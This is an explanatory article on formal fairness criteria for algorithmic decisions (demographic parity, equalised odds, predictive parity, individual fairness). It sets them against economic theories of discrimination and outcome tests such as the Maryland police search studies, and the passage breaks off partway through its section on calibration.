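# Fairness Criteria for Algorithmic Decisions and the Economic Critique of Them

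## The decision, the merit it predicts and the outcomes it causes

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to judge the decisions about people that algorithms make or guide. Employers use these algorithms to choose whom to interview, banks to approve loans, courts to decide who waits for trial in jail, and hospitals to pick patients for preventive care. The algorithm estimates something that nobody can observe yet, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the institution acts on the estimate. Computer scientists have proposed many formal definitions of a fair decision. Economists have studied discrimination since the 1950s and developed several of the ideas behind these definitions. Researchers disagree about which definition is right, and some think most of the definitions protect the wrong people's interests.

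In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) describes an imaginary company that wants to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. It leaves the decision to an algorithm that predicts each person's contribution. The algorithm passes over several Black employees, including Lakisha and Jamal, and selects their White colleagues Emily and Greg. An audit finds that it passed over Lakisha because it predicted from historical data that she was more likely than her colleagues to have children, and Jamal because it predicted that he was more likely to look after elderly relatives. Either duty might keep an employee from working outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the algorithm does not discriminate, because it maximises profit, as the company intended.

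Lakisha could object that the company's predictions about her are wrong; perhaps she plans no children, or would work late anyway. The company has its own reason to correct such mistakes, since they cost it money. But suppose the predictions are as good as anyone can make them. The economist can then defensibly call the decision fair in the sense that the company treated alike any two employees whom it expected to be equally profitable, whatever their race. Lakisha can accept all of that and still argue that profit is a poor reason to hold a child against her, or that the company could have arranged the senior job around regular hours. She can also point to the income and standing she has lost, which the testimony did not cover.

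Kasy compares the company with a university that admits students on their predicted grades. The university applies different cut-offs to different demographic groups to correct part of the under-representation of minorities. John, a rejected White applicant, complains, and an auditor finds the algorithm biased because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently. The same idea of fairness therefore finds no bias at the company, which left Black employees behind, but finds bias at the university, which was trying to narrow a gap. Kasy counts this against the idea. A defender could reply that John, too, has a claim to be judged on his record. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) gives a later version of the company's case, in which an algorithm rules out interview candidates who are likely to have care duties. Kasy insists that nothing has gone wrong with the optimisation,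 whose result is good for profits but bad for parents and carers.

### The employer's decision

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) use a small model that helps distinguish these complaints. They argue that the leading definitions of fairness make the decision-maker's own goal the moral standard, but one can use the model without accepting that argument.

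An employer has a pool of applicants and makes a yes-or-no decision about each. The letter W stands for that decision, the *treatment*: W = 1 if the employer hires the person and W = 0 if not. M stands for *merit*, by which Kasy and Abebe mean whatever the decision-maker cares about and tries to predict. For an employer that is productivity, the money a worker would bring in. Hiring anyone costs c, the wage, which is the same for every applicant. The employer cannot observe M in advance but does observe *features* X, such as qualifications, test scores and past jobs. A records whether the person belongs to a particular *group*, such as a race or a gender, and may or may not be among the features that the employer uses. (Kasy's 2024 review has the same model, with D in place of W and w in place of c.)

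The employer wants to make

E[W(M − c)]

as large as possible, where E means the average over all applicants. Someone the employer rejects adds nothing to this average, because W is 0. Someone it hires adds M − c, productivity less the wage. An employer who could see M would simply hire everyone whose M is above c.

Without that foresight, the employer needs a prediction, m(x) = E[M | X = x], which is the average merit of people whose features are x. Machine-learning methods estimate this function from past records, but Kasy and Abebe set estimation error aside by assuming that the employer already knows it. Let w(x) be the share of applicants with features x whom the employer hires. Because the employer sees only X, its choice among people with identical features cannot depend on who is more productive, and the objective becomes E[w(X)(m(X) − c)]. This average has a separate term for each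 set of features, so the profit-maximising rule is a threshold. The employer should hire everyone whose m(x) is above c, since each such hire adds to expected profit, and no one whose m(x) is below c.

Suppose the wage is £30,000 and 100 people apply. Sixty hold a certificate, and people like them bring in £34,000 on average. People like the other forty, who have no certificate, bring in £27,000 on average. Under the rule, the employer hires the sixty and expects a profit of £240,000. Hiring all 100 would reduce that to £120,000. The £27,000 average for the forty combines ten people who would bring in £39,000 each and thirty who would bring in £23,000 each. The employer therefore rejects ten people who would each have earned it a £9,000 profit, but this is still the best decision available to it because nothing in X distinguishes them from the other thirty.

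Merit is often binary. A borrower repays (M = 1) or defaults (M = 0), and m(x) is the probability of repayment. If the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, c is 0.8. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the predicted trait, E[M | A = a]. If 90 per cent of applicants in one group would repay and 75 per cent in another, a lender who could foresee repayment perfectly would approve those same percentages without looking at group membership. Kasy expects base rates to differ wherever groups are unequal before the decision. For example, people with no savings may miss a payment after one bad month, so when a lender applies a threshold to predicted repayment, groups with less savings get less access to credit.

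The cost c need not be money. A university with a fixed number of places pays no wage, but each place it gives to one applicant is unavailable to others. Kasy and Abebe let c represent this scarcity, in which case it equals the predicted performance of the last student admitted.

### Merit and outcome

The expression E[W(M − c)] does not include what happens to the applicant after the decision. Kasy and Abebe call this the *outcome*, Y, and define it as what the affected person cares about. They point out that this departs from the usual vocabulary, in which "outcome" often means what the algorithm predicts, which they call M.

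In hiring, M is productivity and Y is income. Suppose one applicant has expected productivity just above the wage and two other job offers, while another has expected productivity just below the wage and faces a year without work. The employer gains by hiring the first, although the job would matter far more to the second. In bail decisions, the court wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend, while the defendant cares about days in jail. A jailed defendant loses the same amount of time whether or not they would have committed a crime if released. Reoffending also matters to its possible victims, so merit here concerns more people than the decision-maker, which may not be true of a firm's profit.

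"Merit" here does not imply moral approval. In one of Kasy's examples, a medical provider offers preventive care to the patients most likely to develop chronic illness, so "merit" is the risk of getting sick. In the promotion case, Lakisha's merit falls because the algorithm expects her to have children.

| Symbol | Name | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Treatment | A job | Detention before trial |
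| M | Merit | Productivity | Reoffending |
| X | Features | Qualifications, test scores, past jobs | Age, charge, criminal record |
| A | Group | Race or gender | Race or gender |
| c | Cost | The wage | The risk above which the judge detains |
| Y | Outcome | Income | Days in jail |

The treatment W in the first row may be a benefit or a harm. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that distribute society's "resources and sanctions", and W covers both. A high treatment rate benefits a group when W is a job and harms it when W is detention. The threshold rule also depends on what W means. If W meant release and M meant reoffending, a judge following the rule would free exactly the defendants most likely to reoffend. Either W has to mean detention, as in the table, or M has to mean not reoffending. Kasy and Abebe use both conventions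 for W. When they introduce the model, their example of a treatment is release from jail. In their study of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, W = 1 means a high risk score.

Once M and Y are separated, the debate has two main questions: whether differences in merit can justify treating people unequally, and how the treatment affects people's lives.

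### What a decision does to people

A researcher who wants to know what a decision did to someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this comparison with *potential outcomes*. Each person has two of them: Y1, the outcome with the treatment, and Y0, the outcome without it. The one that comes about is

Y = W·Y1 + (1 − W)·Y0.

When W is 1, the second term is zero and Y equals Y1; when W is 0, Y equals Y0. The effect of the decision on that person is Y1 − Y0. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because each applicant is either hired or rejected. Y0 is usually not zero, since a rejected applicant may find other work. For someone with an offer of £28,000 elsewhere, a job that pays £30,000 adds only £2,000 in earnings. The equation also assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. Kasy keeps that assumption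 for simplicity, but it would fail for an employer so large that its hiring changes local wages.

Most changes to an algorithm help some people and hurt others, so judging a change overall requires a way to weigh the gains against the losses. Economists use a *social welfare function*, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one number. A common kind converts each person's Y into a value v(Y) and averages the values. If v is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly as Y grows, an extra pound counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

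If v is the natural logarithm of income, an extra £1,000 raises v by about 0.025 for Ruth, who earns £40,000, and by about 0.095 for Daniel, who earns £10,000. A single extra pound raises v about four times as much for Daniel as for Ruth, because his income is a quarter of hers.

Suppose that both apply for the last place on a training course, which would raise Ruth's income to £50,000 and Daniel's to £18,000. If Ruth has the higher predicted exam mark, a college that selects on marks takes her. Someone who adds up pounds would also choose Ruth, because she would gain £10,000 and Daniel £8,000. Someone who uses the logarithm would choose Daniel, because v would rise by 0.59 if he got the place and by 0.22 if Ruth did. The exam mark matters to this last calculation only if it helps to predict how much each of them would gain.

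A person's *welfare weight* is the rise in social welfare per unit of a small gain to that person, which is the derivative of the social welfare function with respect to that person's outcome. With the logarithm, the weight is proportional to one divided by income. Multiplying weights by gains gives a quick estimate of a policy's effect, but the estimate is accurate only for small changes. For the training course it would give 0.25 for Ruth and 0.80 for Daniel, which ranks them correctly but overstates the welfare gain from training Daniel by more than a third.

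People disagree about how fast the weights should fall as income rises. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the British government assumes an elasticity of 1.0, which corresponds to the logarithm. The guidance also lists estimates of 1.3, at which a pound for Daniel would count about six times as much as a pound for Ruth, and 1.5, at which it would count about eight times as much. The Treasury uses the elasticity to compare benefits at different dates, so applying it to rich and poor people today goes beyond that use. Other positions lie well outside this range. Adding up pounds gives everyone the same weight. The textbook chapter *Justice & Research* describes this practice as common in economic models, very anti-egalitarian and without theoretical justification. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, which puts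 all the weight on them.

The choice is a value judgement, so data cannot settle it. The economist Charles Manski notes that Paul Samuelson, in 1947, gave society the responsibility for specifying the welfare function. Society has supplied only vague phrases such as "general welfare", so economists have had to hypothesise their own functions. Manski bases his partly on conjecture about what a society values and partly on studies of what its people prefer, with some concern for mathematical convenience.

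Someone also has to decide whose well-being the function includes. A function that covers only job applicants leaves out the firm's owners, and one that covers only defendants leaves out victims of crime. Kasy allows for a compromise that gives the decision-maker's profits some weight alongside the welfare of the people it makes decisions about. Well-being could mean legal rights, resources such as income and health, the options a person actually has, or how life turns out by the person's own standards.

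Libertarians in the tradition of John Locke consider an outcome just if it came about through private property, contracts and voluntary exchange, regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. They could let the company in Kasy's example promote whomever it liked, within its contracts, without needing the economist's testimony about profit or an estimate of what Lakisha lost.

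## 1957 to 2001: discrimination defined as a sacrifice of profit

The economist who testifies in Kasy's promotion story uses "discrimination" in a technical sense that goes back to Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Becker treated prejudice as a taste that people will pay to satisfy. A prejudiced employer gives up income to avoid employing members of a group, and a prejudiced worker or customer does so to avoid working with them or buying from them. Becker's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* measures the strength of people's prejudice by how much they are willing to give up.

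In the hiring model, a prejudiced employer acts as if each member of the disliked group cost an extra amount d, which Becker called a discrimination coefficient. The employer hires them only if m(x) is above c + d, instead of c. If the wage is £30,000 and d is £4,000, the employer turns away a member of the group who would bring in £33,000, and so forgoes a £3,000 profit. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*. An employer who maximises profit cannot be discriminating in this sense, however few members of the group it hires.

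The economist Kenneth Arrow took Becker's theory to predict that unprejudiced firms would eventually drive out prejudiced ones, because prejudice reduces profit. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, called that reading erroneous, because the result depends on how prejudice varies among employers and on the firms' production technology. Becker also thought that employees and customers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and saw no general reason for competition to remove their prejudice. If a car dealer's customers avoid Black salespeople, the dealer may maximise profit by hiring only White ones, and an auditor who looked for lost profit would then find none.

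Becker points out in his encyclopedia entry that refusing to hire members of a group costs an employer nothing when an equal-pay law keeps their wages from falling, so the law may raise their unemployment. Unprejudiced firms also don't always bid wages back up. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a 1995 model by the economist Dan Black in which workers have to search for jobs. Because some employers will not hire Black workers, those workers expect a longer search and accept lower pay, so even unprejudiced firms offer them less.

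### When group membership helps prediction

An employer without any prejudice may still treat groups differently. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps considered an employer who sees an applicant's group and a test score s, which equals the applicant's productivity plus random noise. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction of merit is a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the average productivity μ of the applicant's group:

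m = k·s + (1 − k)·μ

The weight k is the variance of productivity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. The noisier the test, the more the employer relies on the group average.

Suppose k is one half, and productivity averages £34,000 in one group and £26,000 in the other. Two applicants, one from each group, both score £32,000. The employer predicts £33,000 for the first and £29,000 for the second, and at a wage of £30,000 it hires only the first. Members of the first group need a score above £26,000, while members of the second need one above £34,000. This is called *statistical discrimination*. By Becker's measure the employer has done nothing wrong, since ignoring group membership would lower its expected profit. But Patty and Penn (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that US law bars employers from basing hiring on gender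 even where gender is correlated with skill.

Groups with the same average productivity can also fare differently if the test is noisier for one of them. Suppose both groups average £28,000, and k is three quarters in the first and one quarter in the second. If a worker scores £32,000, the employer predicts £31,000 if the worker is from the first group and £29,000 if from the second. For scores below the average the ranking reverses, because the employer gives less weight to a noisy score whether it is high or low.

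Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that this was not economic discrimination. If each worker's wage equals predicted productivity, the gains and losses cancel out and both groups earn the same on average. They reserved the term for cases in which equally productive groups receive different average pay, which can happen when employers dislike risk. A yes-or-no hiring decision at a fixed wage can also produce unequal outcomes for equally productive groups. If productivity in the example has a standard deviation of £4,000, the employer hires about 28 per cent of the group with the accurate test and 16 per cent of the group with the noisy one. If both groups' average productivity were above the wage, the employer would hire more of the group with the noisy test.

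Phelps took the group averages as given, but Arrow argued in 1973 that employers' beliefs could help produce them. In a 1993 model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, two identical groups of workers decide whether to pay for training that employers cannot observe directly. If employers expect few members of one group to train, they doubt even a good test result from that group, so its members gain less from training and fewer of them train. The employers' belief is then accurate, but employers and workers would both be better off if everyone expected more of the group to train.

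According to Onuchic, newer theories drop the assumption that employers' beliefs are correct, or ask how employers learn about workers. An employer with mistaken beliefs can lose profit without any taste for discrimination, so a sacrifice of profit no longer proves prejudice. In a model by Arjada Bardhi, Yingni Guo and Bruno Strulovici, an employer first tries the slightly more promising of two nearly equal workers. Where good workers are revealed by their successes, as in research, the employer soon tries the second worker if the first has no success. Where bad workers are revealed by their failures, as with airline pilots, the first worker keeps the job until a failure occurs, and the second may never get a chance.

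The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager complained in 2020 that economists still overlooked discrimination through organisational rules and laws, which can occur without prejudice or guesses about productivity. Onuchic finds some economic models closer to this idea, including one in which people refuse partners from another group because they fear their own group will shun them. Onuchic also concedes that economic theory explains little about why particular groups suffer discrimination.

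### The hit-rate test

Researchers can rarely observe the profit that a prejudiced decision-maker gives up, so Becker suggested looking at how the decisions turned out. Studies of mortgage lending had compared rejection rates among applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, but the banks might have known things about the applicants that the researchers did not. Becker proposed comparing the profits on loans to minority and White borrowers instead. If a bank discriminates, its loans to minority borrowers should be more profitable, because it would accept barely profitable White applicants whom it would have turned down if they were Black. This comparison is called the *outcome test*. In policing, where a successful search is a hit, it is also called the hit-rate test.

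Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied the idea to police searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued the state police in 1993 over racial profiling, and the settlement required the police to record their stops and searches. Between January 1995 and September 1996, 80 per cent of the motorists they searched on the road were Black, compared with 18 per cent of all motorists on it. Knowles, Persico and Todd asked whether the disparity reflected prejudice or an effort to make as many arrests as possible.

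The model appears in full in a 1999 working paper by Knowles and colleagues. An officer gains 1 from finding drugs and loses c, between 0 and 1, on each search. A prejudiced officer has a lower c for one group, and so searches its members on weaker suspicion. A driver who carries drugs gains u if the police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If γ is the chance of a search, carrying drugs is worth (1 − γ)u − γj on average, which is zero when γ = u/(u + j).

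If drivers of some recognisable kind carried drugs with a probability above c, officers would search them all, and carrying would stop being worthwhile. If the probability were below c, officers would search none of them, and more would carry. In equilibrium, drivers of every kind therefore carry drugs with probability c, and the police search each kind at the rate u/(u + j). Everyone in a group whom the police might search is then equally likely to have drugs, so the group's hit rate equals c. A researcher can compare hit rates without knowing what the officers saw.

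An unprejudiced police force can still search two groups at different rates. If drivers in one group lose four times as much by being caught as they gain by carrying contraband, the police search 20 per cent of them. If drivers in another group lose one and a half times what they gain, the police search 40 per cent. The hit rate would be the same in both groups.

The records covered 1,590 searches from January 1995 to January 1999, of which 63 per cent were of Black drivers, 29 per cent of White drivers and 6 per cent of Hispanic drivers. The police found drugs in 34 per cent of their searches of Black drivers and 32 per cent of their searches of White drivers. Knowles and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.33, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time if the true rates were equal. They concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice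 against Black drivers. The police found drugs in only 11 per cent of their searches of Hispanic drivers, which in the model implies prejudice against them, although this rate is based on just 97 searches.

These results count any amount of the listed drugs as a hit. In the published article, Knowles and colleagues warn that if the police care only about large finds, the same data would suggest bias against White drivers. They also do not claim that equal hit rates made the searches fair. Their working paper acknowledges that searches burden innocent drivers, and do so more often for those in the group that the police search more.

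Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, repeated the test with the Maryland police's searches on other roads as well.

| Searches | White | Black | Hispanic | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95, 1995–99 (original study) | 32% | 34% | 11% | 1,570 |
| All roads, 1995–99 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 5,306 |
| All roads, 1995–2006 | 38.0% | 27.9% | 8.3% | 18,927 |
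| Interstate 95 only, 1995–2006 | 27.7% | 26.1% | 7.7% | 6,577 |
| Other roads only, 1995–2006 | 40.8% | 29.3% | 9.5% | 12,346 |

On Interstate 95 the Black and White rates again did not differ significantly. Elsewhere the Black rate was far lower, which suggests prejudice under the model. Sanga thought the police might have changed their behaviour on the road in the lawsuit. Search costs may also vary by location, and controlling for location explained about a fifth of the gap between Black and White drivers.

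All these readings depend on the equilibrium argument, which assumes that drivers know how likely the police are to search them and that there are enough officers to deter any kind of driver from always carrying drugs. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, used a more general model and found that the Maryland data could fit prejudice against Black drivers, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the original model with further evidence from Maryland.

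### The margin and the average

Without the equilibrium argument, the test has a basic weakness. Prejudice affects the person at the margin, whom the decision-maker only just accepts or rejects, but a hit rate averages over everyone treated. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

Kasy derives the test from profit maximisation to show what it needs. A decision-maker can gain by swapping one person for another if someone with higher predicted merit is going untreated while someone with lower predicted merit is treated. If group membership is the only thing the decision-maker observes, everyone in a group has the same predicted merit, and this reduces to comparing group averages. An unprejudiced decision-maker who treats some but not all of each group should then satisfy

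E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0],

a formula that computer scientists later adopted as a fairness criterion under the name predictive parity.

Kasy's counterexample adds a signal Z that the police can see and the researcher cannot. A search costs 0.5. In each of two groups, half the drivers carry drugs and half have Z = 1. In group 1, all the drivers with Z = 1 carry drugs and none of the others do. In group 0, three quarters of the drivers with Z = 1 carry drugs, and so do one quarter of the others. The police do best to search only the drivers with Z = 1, because their chances of carrying drugs, 1 and 3/4, are above the cost of a search, while the others' chances, 0 and 1/4, are below it. The police then search half of each group and apply the same threshold to both. Yet the hit rate is 1 in group 1 and 3/4 in group 0, so by the test, the police are biased against group 0.

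If the police responded by moving 20 searches from group 0 to group 1, they would lose 15 finds on average and gain none, because they already search every driver in group 1 who carries drugs. Knowles and colleagues could answer that drivers who were certain to be searched would stop carrying drugs, so the situation in the example could not last. That answer is weaker for loans or jobs, because closer scrutiny alone cannot make an applicant creditworthy or productive.

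*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) constructs a case in which search rates and hit rates both mislead. The police search 71 per cent of one group and 64 per cent of another, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. Both comparisons suggest bias against the first group, but the same rates could also arise if the police searched the first group above a 30 per cent chance of contraband and the second above only 25 per cent, and so treated the second group worse. This can happen if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the second group. Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimated the search thresholds, using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test could give misleading results in practice.

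Their method relies on assumptions about the shape of each group's risk distribution. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, need a weaker assumption, that as predicted merit rises, the share of people at that level who belong to a given group only rises or only falls. One group then tends to have better prospects throughout. If a lender applied a single threshold, that group's approval and repayment rates would be at least as high as the other's. A group that is approved less often but repays more often must therefore face a higher threshold. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law students, defendants and police stops, though they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches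 of Black and Hispanic people. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) adapts the approach to test whether conferences hold some groups' papers to a higher standard.

### Test fairness before 1980

Educational testers met a related problem decades before computer scientists did, as Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019). In the 1960s Anne Cleary compared the college grades of Black and White students with the grades that their admission test scores predicted. She considered a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. Robert Thorndike replied in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still be unfair to a group as a whole. He wanted colleges to admit each group in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed.

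Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 60 high scorers in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80 per cent of high scorers and 40 per cent of low scorers would pass the course. The test satisfies Cleary's criterion because a score means the same in both groups. If the college admits only high scorers, it takes 60 people from the first group, where 64 would have passed, but only 20 from the second, where 48 would have passed. This violates Thorndike's criterion because the number admitted from each group is not proportional to the number who would have passed.

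Also in 1971, Richard Darlington showed that several such definitions agree only in special cases. He proposed that institutions instead decide openly how much predicted performance to give up to admit more people from a particular group. By Becker's measure, a college that gave up any predicted performance for this purpose would be discriminating against the other applicants.

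## 2012 to 2017: the formal fairness criteria

Computer scientists took up these questions again in the 2010s, when advertisers, lenders and courts were starting to act on predictions from large data sets. The simplest safeguard was to withhold group membership from the algorithm, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this ineffective because other features can reveal the group. For example, the languages an applicant's family speaks at home may indicate the applicant's race. Researchers therefore wrote conditions that the decisions themselves had to meet.

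Most of these conditions compare rates between groups, and an example shows how they differ. An employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups and hires everyone who holds a certificate and nobody else. Merit, M, is 1 for a productive applicant and 0 for an unproductive one.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Not hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Productive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | Unproductive | 10 | 40 | 50 |
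| 1 | Productive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | Unproductive | 16 | 64 | 80 |

### Equal hiring rates

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, holds when the decision-maker treats each group at the same rate:

E[W | A = 1] = E[W | A = 0]

Toon Calders and colleagues built classifiers to meet this condition in 2009. The employer in the example hired 50 per cent of group 0 and 32 per cent of group 1, and so fails it. The criterion suits someone who distrusts the employer's measure of merit or thinks past injustice explains the gap in merit. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

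A second version divides one rate by the other, E[W | A = 1] / E[W | A = 0], which gives 0.64 here. In the United States, people often take a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, under the four-fifths or 80 per cent rule. Kasy points out that both versions define perfect equality in the same way but measure departures from it differently. Hiring rates of 2 and 1 per cent are only one percentage point apart, yet their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90 and 75 per cent are 15 points apart but pass the four-fifths threshold. The employer in the example could reach the threshold by hiring eight more people from group 1 or ten fewer from group 0, though the second option would help nobody in group 1.

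Demographic parity does not restrict which members of a group the employer picks. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, presented at a conference in 2012, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe three ways this can go wrong. First, a firm might interview unqualified members of a minority, then cite their failure as a reason to stop interviewing anyone from that minority. Second, if the ablest students in one culture go into engineering and the ablest in another go into finance, a firm that recruits only from finance will miss the best people in the first culture, even if it takes equal shares of both. Third, an advertiser could show an advert to equal shares of two groups but choose people in one group who would never want the product.

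Hardt and colleagues add that demographic parity can rule out perfect decisions. If the employer could foresee productivity and hired exactly the productive applicants, it would take 50 people from group 0 and 20 from group 1, and the ratio would fall to 0.4.

*Conditional statistical parity* makes the comparison only among people who share certain features X′ that somebody has judged legitimate:

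E[W | A = 1, X′ = x′] = E[W | A = 0, X′ = x′]

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that a court should detain Black and White defendants at equal rates if they have the same number of prior convictions. If X′ is the certificate, the employer satisfies the criterion, because in both groups it hires everyone who has the certificate and no one who lacks it. But if members of group 1 had less chance to earn a certificate, the comparison would hide that disadvantage. Economists have long made similar comparisons with Oaxaca–Blinder decompositions, which split a gap between two groups into a part that chosen characteristics account for and a remainder. Kasy notes that economists have argued for just as long about which characteristics to include.

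### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed to compare individuals instead of groups. Their criterion, *individual fairness*, starts from a distance d(x, x′) between 0 and 1, which measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If w(x) is the chance that the employer hires someone with features x, the criterion for a yes-or-no decision is

|w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

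for every pair of people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of the job, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 per cent. An ordinary cut-off breaks the condition, since it gives certainty to someone just above the line and no chance to someone just below. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker use lotteries. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so they look for the rule that costs the decision-maker least among all those that satisfy it.

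The criterion's effect then depends on who sets the distance. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They had reason not to leave it to the seller, because in 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* had described a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which the lender Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. But they concede that finding a suitable distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *FairExpand* (2025) deals with cases where only partial information about similarity is available.

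Individual fairness can permit large gaps between groups. Suppose we pair each member of one group with a member of another group of the same size, making the average distance within pairs as small as possible. If that average is 0.3, Dwork and colleagues' result implies that the groups' hiring rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. They suggest changing the distance where it reflects unequal access to education, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. With the distance changed this way, the university in Kasy's example might have treated John like similar applicants even though it used different cut-offs.

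### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues returned to groups, but compared only people of the same actual merit. Their weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, is

E[W | M = 1, A = 1] = E[W | M = 1, A = 0]

Each side of the formula is a *true positive rate*, the share of productive applicants whom the employer hires. In the example it is 40 out of 50 in group 0 and 16 out of 20 in group 1, or 0.8 in both. The *false positive rate* is the share of unproductive applicants whom the employer hires. With M = 0 in place of M = 1, the formula is the condition that this rate is equal in the two groups. In the example it is 10 out of 50 in group 0 and 16 out of 80 in group 1, or 0.2 in both. Decisions satisfy *equalised odds* when both conditions hold.

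The intuition behind equalised odds is that a productive applicant should have the same chance of a job whichever group they come from. Unlike demographic parity, it always allows an employer with perfect foresight to hire exactly the productive applicants. It also prevents an algorithm from being accurate only for the majority.

One limitation is that researchers need to know M, and records of it may be biased. Testing for equal error rates also does not show why a score differs between groups, which Hardt and colleagues illustrate with two cases. In the first, a lender's score combines an applicant's financial activity with a feature that merely reveals race, which looks like racial profiling. In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which is correlated with race, and the lender scores people on wealth alone. The score violates equalised odds in both cases, and the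 data on score, race and repayment are identical, so no criterion that uses only these three quantities can distinguish the cases. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer their criterion as a way to find possible problems, and warn that meeting it does not prove fairness.

### Adjusting the thresholds after training

An institution can impose these criteria without rebuilding its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues keep the existing score and change only how the institution turns it into decisions. The institution needs each person's score and group to apply this adjustment, and it also needs past records of merit to calculate it.

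Equal opportunity requires only one threshold per group. Suppose 80 per cent of the people who would repay in one group score above the lender's threshold, but only 50 per cent of those in another do. The lender can lower the second group's threshold, raise the first group's, or do both until the two percentages match. Many pairs of thresholds achieve this, and the method chooses the pair that costs the lender least.

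Equalised odds is harder because both error rates have to match, and moving a threshold changes them together. Suppose an algorithm picks 90 per cent of the productive applicants and 10 per cent of the unproductive ones in one group, but 70 and 30 per cent in another. The employer can follow the algorithm for the second group and use a lottery for the first, hiring three quarters of those it picks and one quarter of those it passes over. The first group's true positive rate becomes

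0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and its false positive rate becomes

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

The rates now match, but only because the employer has made worse decisions about the first group. If the algorithm gives a detailed score, the employer can restrict the lottery to people who score between two thresholds. Even so, equalised odds limits accuracy in every group to what the algorithm can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

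Hardt and colleagues tried the methods on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82 per cent chance of avoiding default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Without any fairness condition, the lender would earn most by setting a separate threshold for each race. A single threshold would earn 99.3 per cent of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Under the single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not, while under demographic parity they were more likely to qualify.

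Hardt and colleagues argued that the criteria move the burden of uncertainty from the badly predicted group to the lender, which can reduce its losses by collecting better data. But they also found that equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race, so the lender does not bear the whole burden.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds also arise outside this method. A court that wants to maximise the crime it prevents, net of the cost of detention, does best with one risk threshold for everyone. If it must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, its best rule generally sets a different threshold for each group. For example, it might detain White defendants whose risk of violent crime is at least 10 per cent, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20 per cent.

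### Predictive parity and calibration

Error rates start from people's merit and ask how the employer treated them. *Predictive parity* starts from the people the employer hired and asks how productive they turned out to be:

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0]

This is the formula behind Becker's outcome test. In the example, 40 of the 50 people hired from group 0 are productive (0.8), but only 16 of the 32 hired from group 1 are (0.5). Under the outcome test, this gap would suggest bias against group 0, but as in Kasy's example of police searches, it need not come from prejudice. An unprejudiced employer with a cost c of 0.4 would make the same hires.

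Predictive parity also permits an employer to neglect a group. If the employer hired only five people from group 1 and four were productive, the share of hires who were productive would be 0.8 in both groups, even though the employer had rejected 16 of group 1's 20 productive applicants.

*Calibration* applies to a score S before anyone turns it into a decision. It holds if, for every value s of the score,

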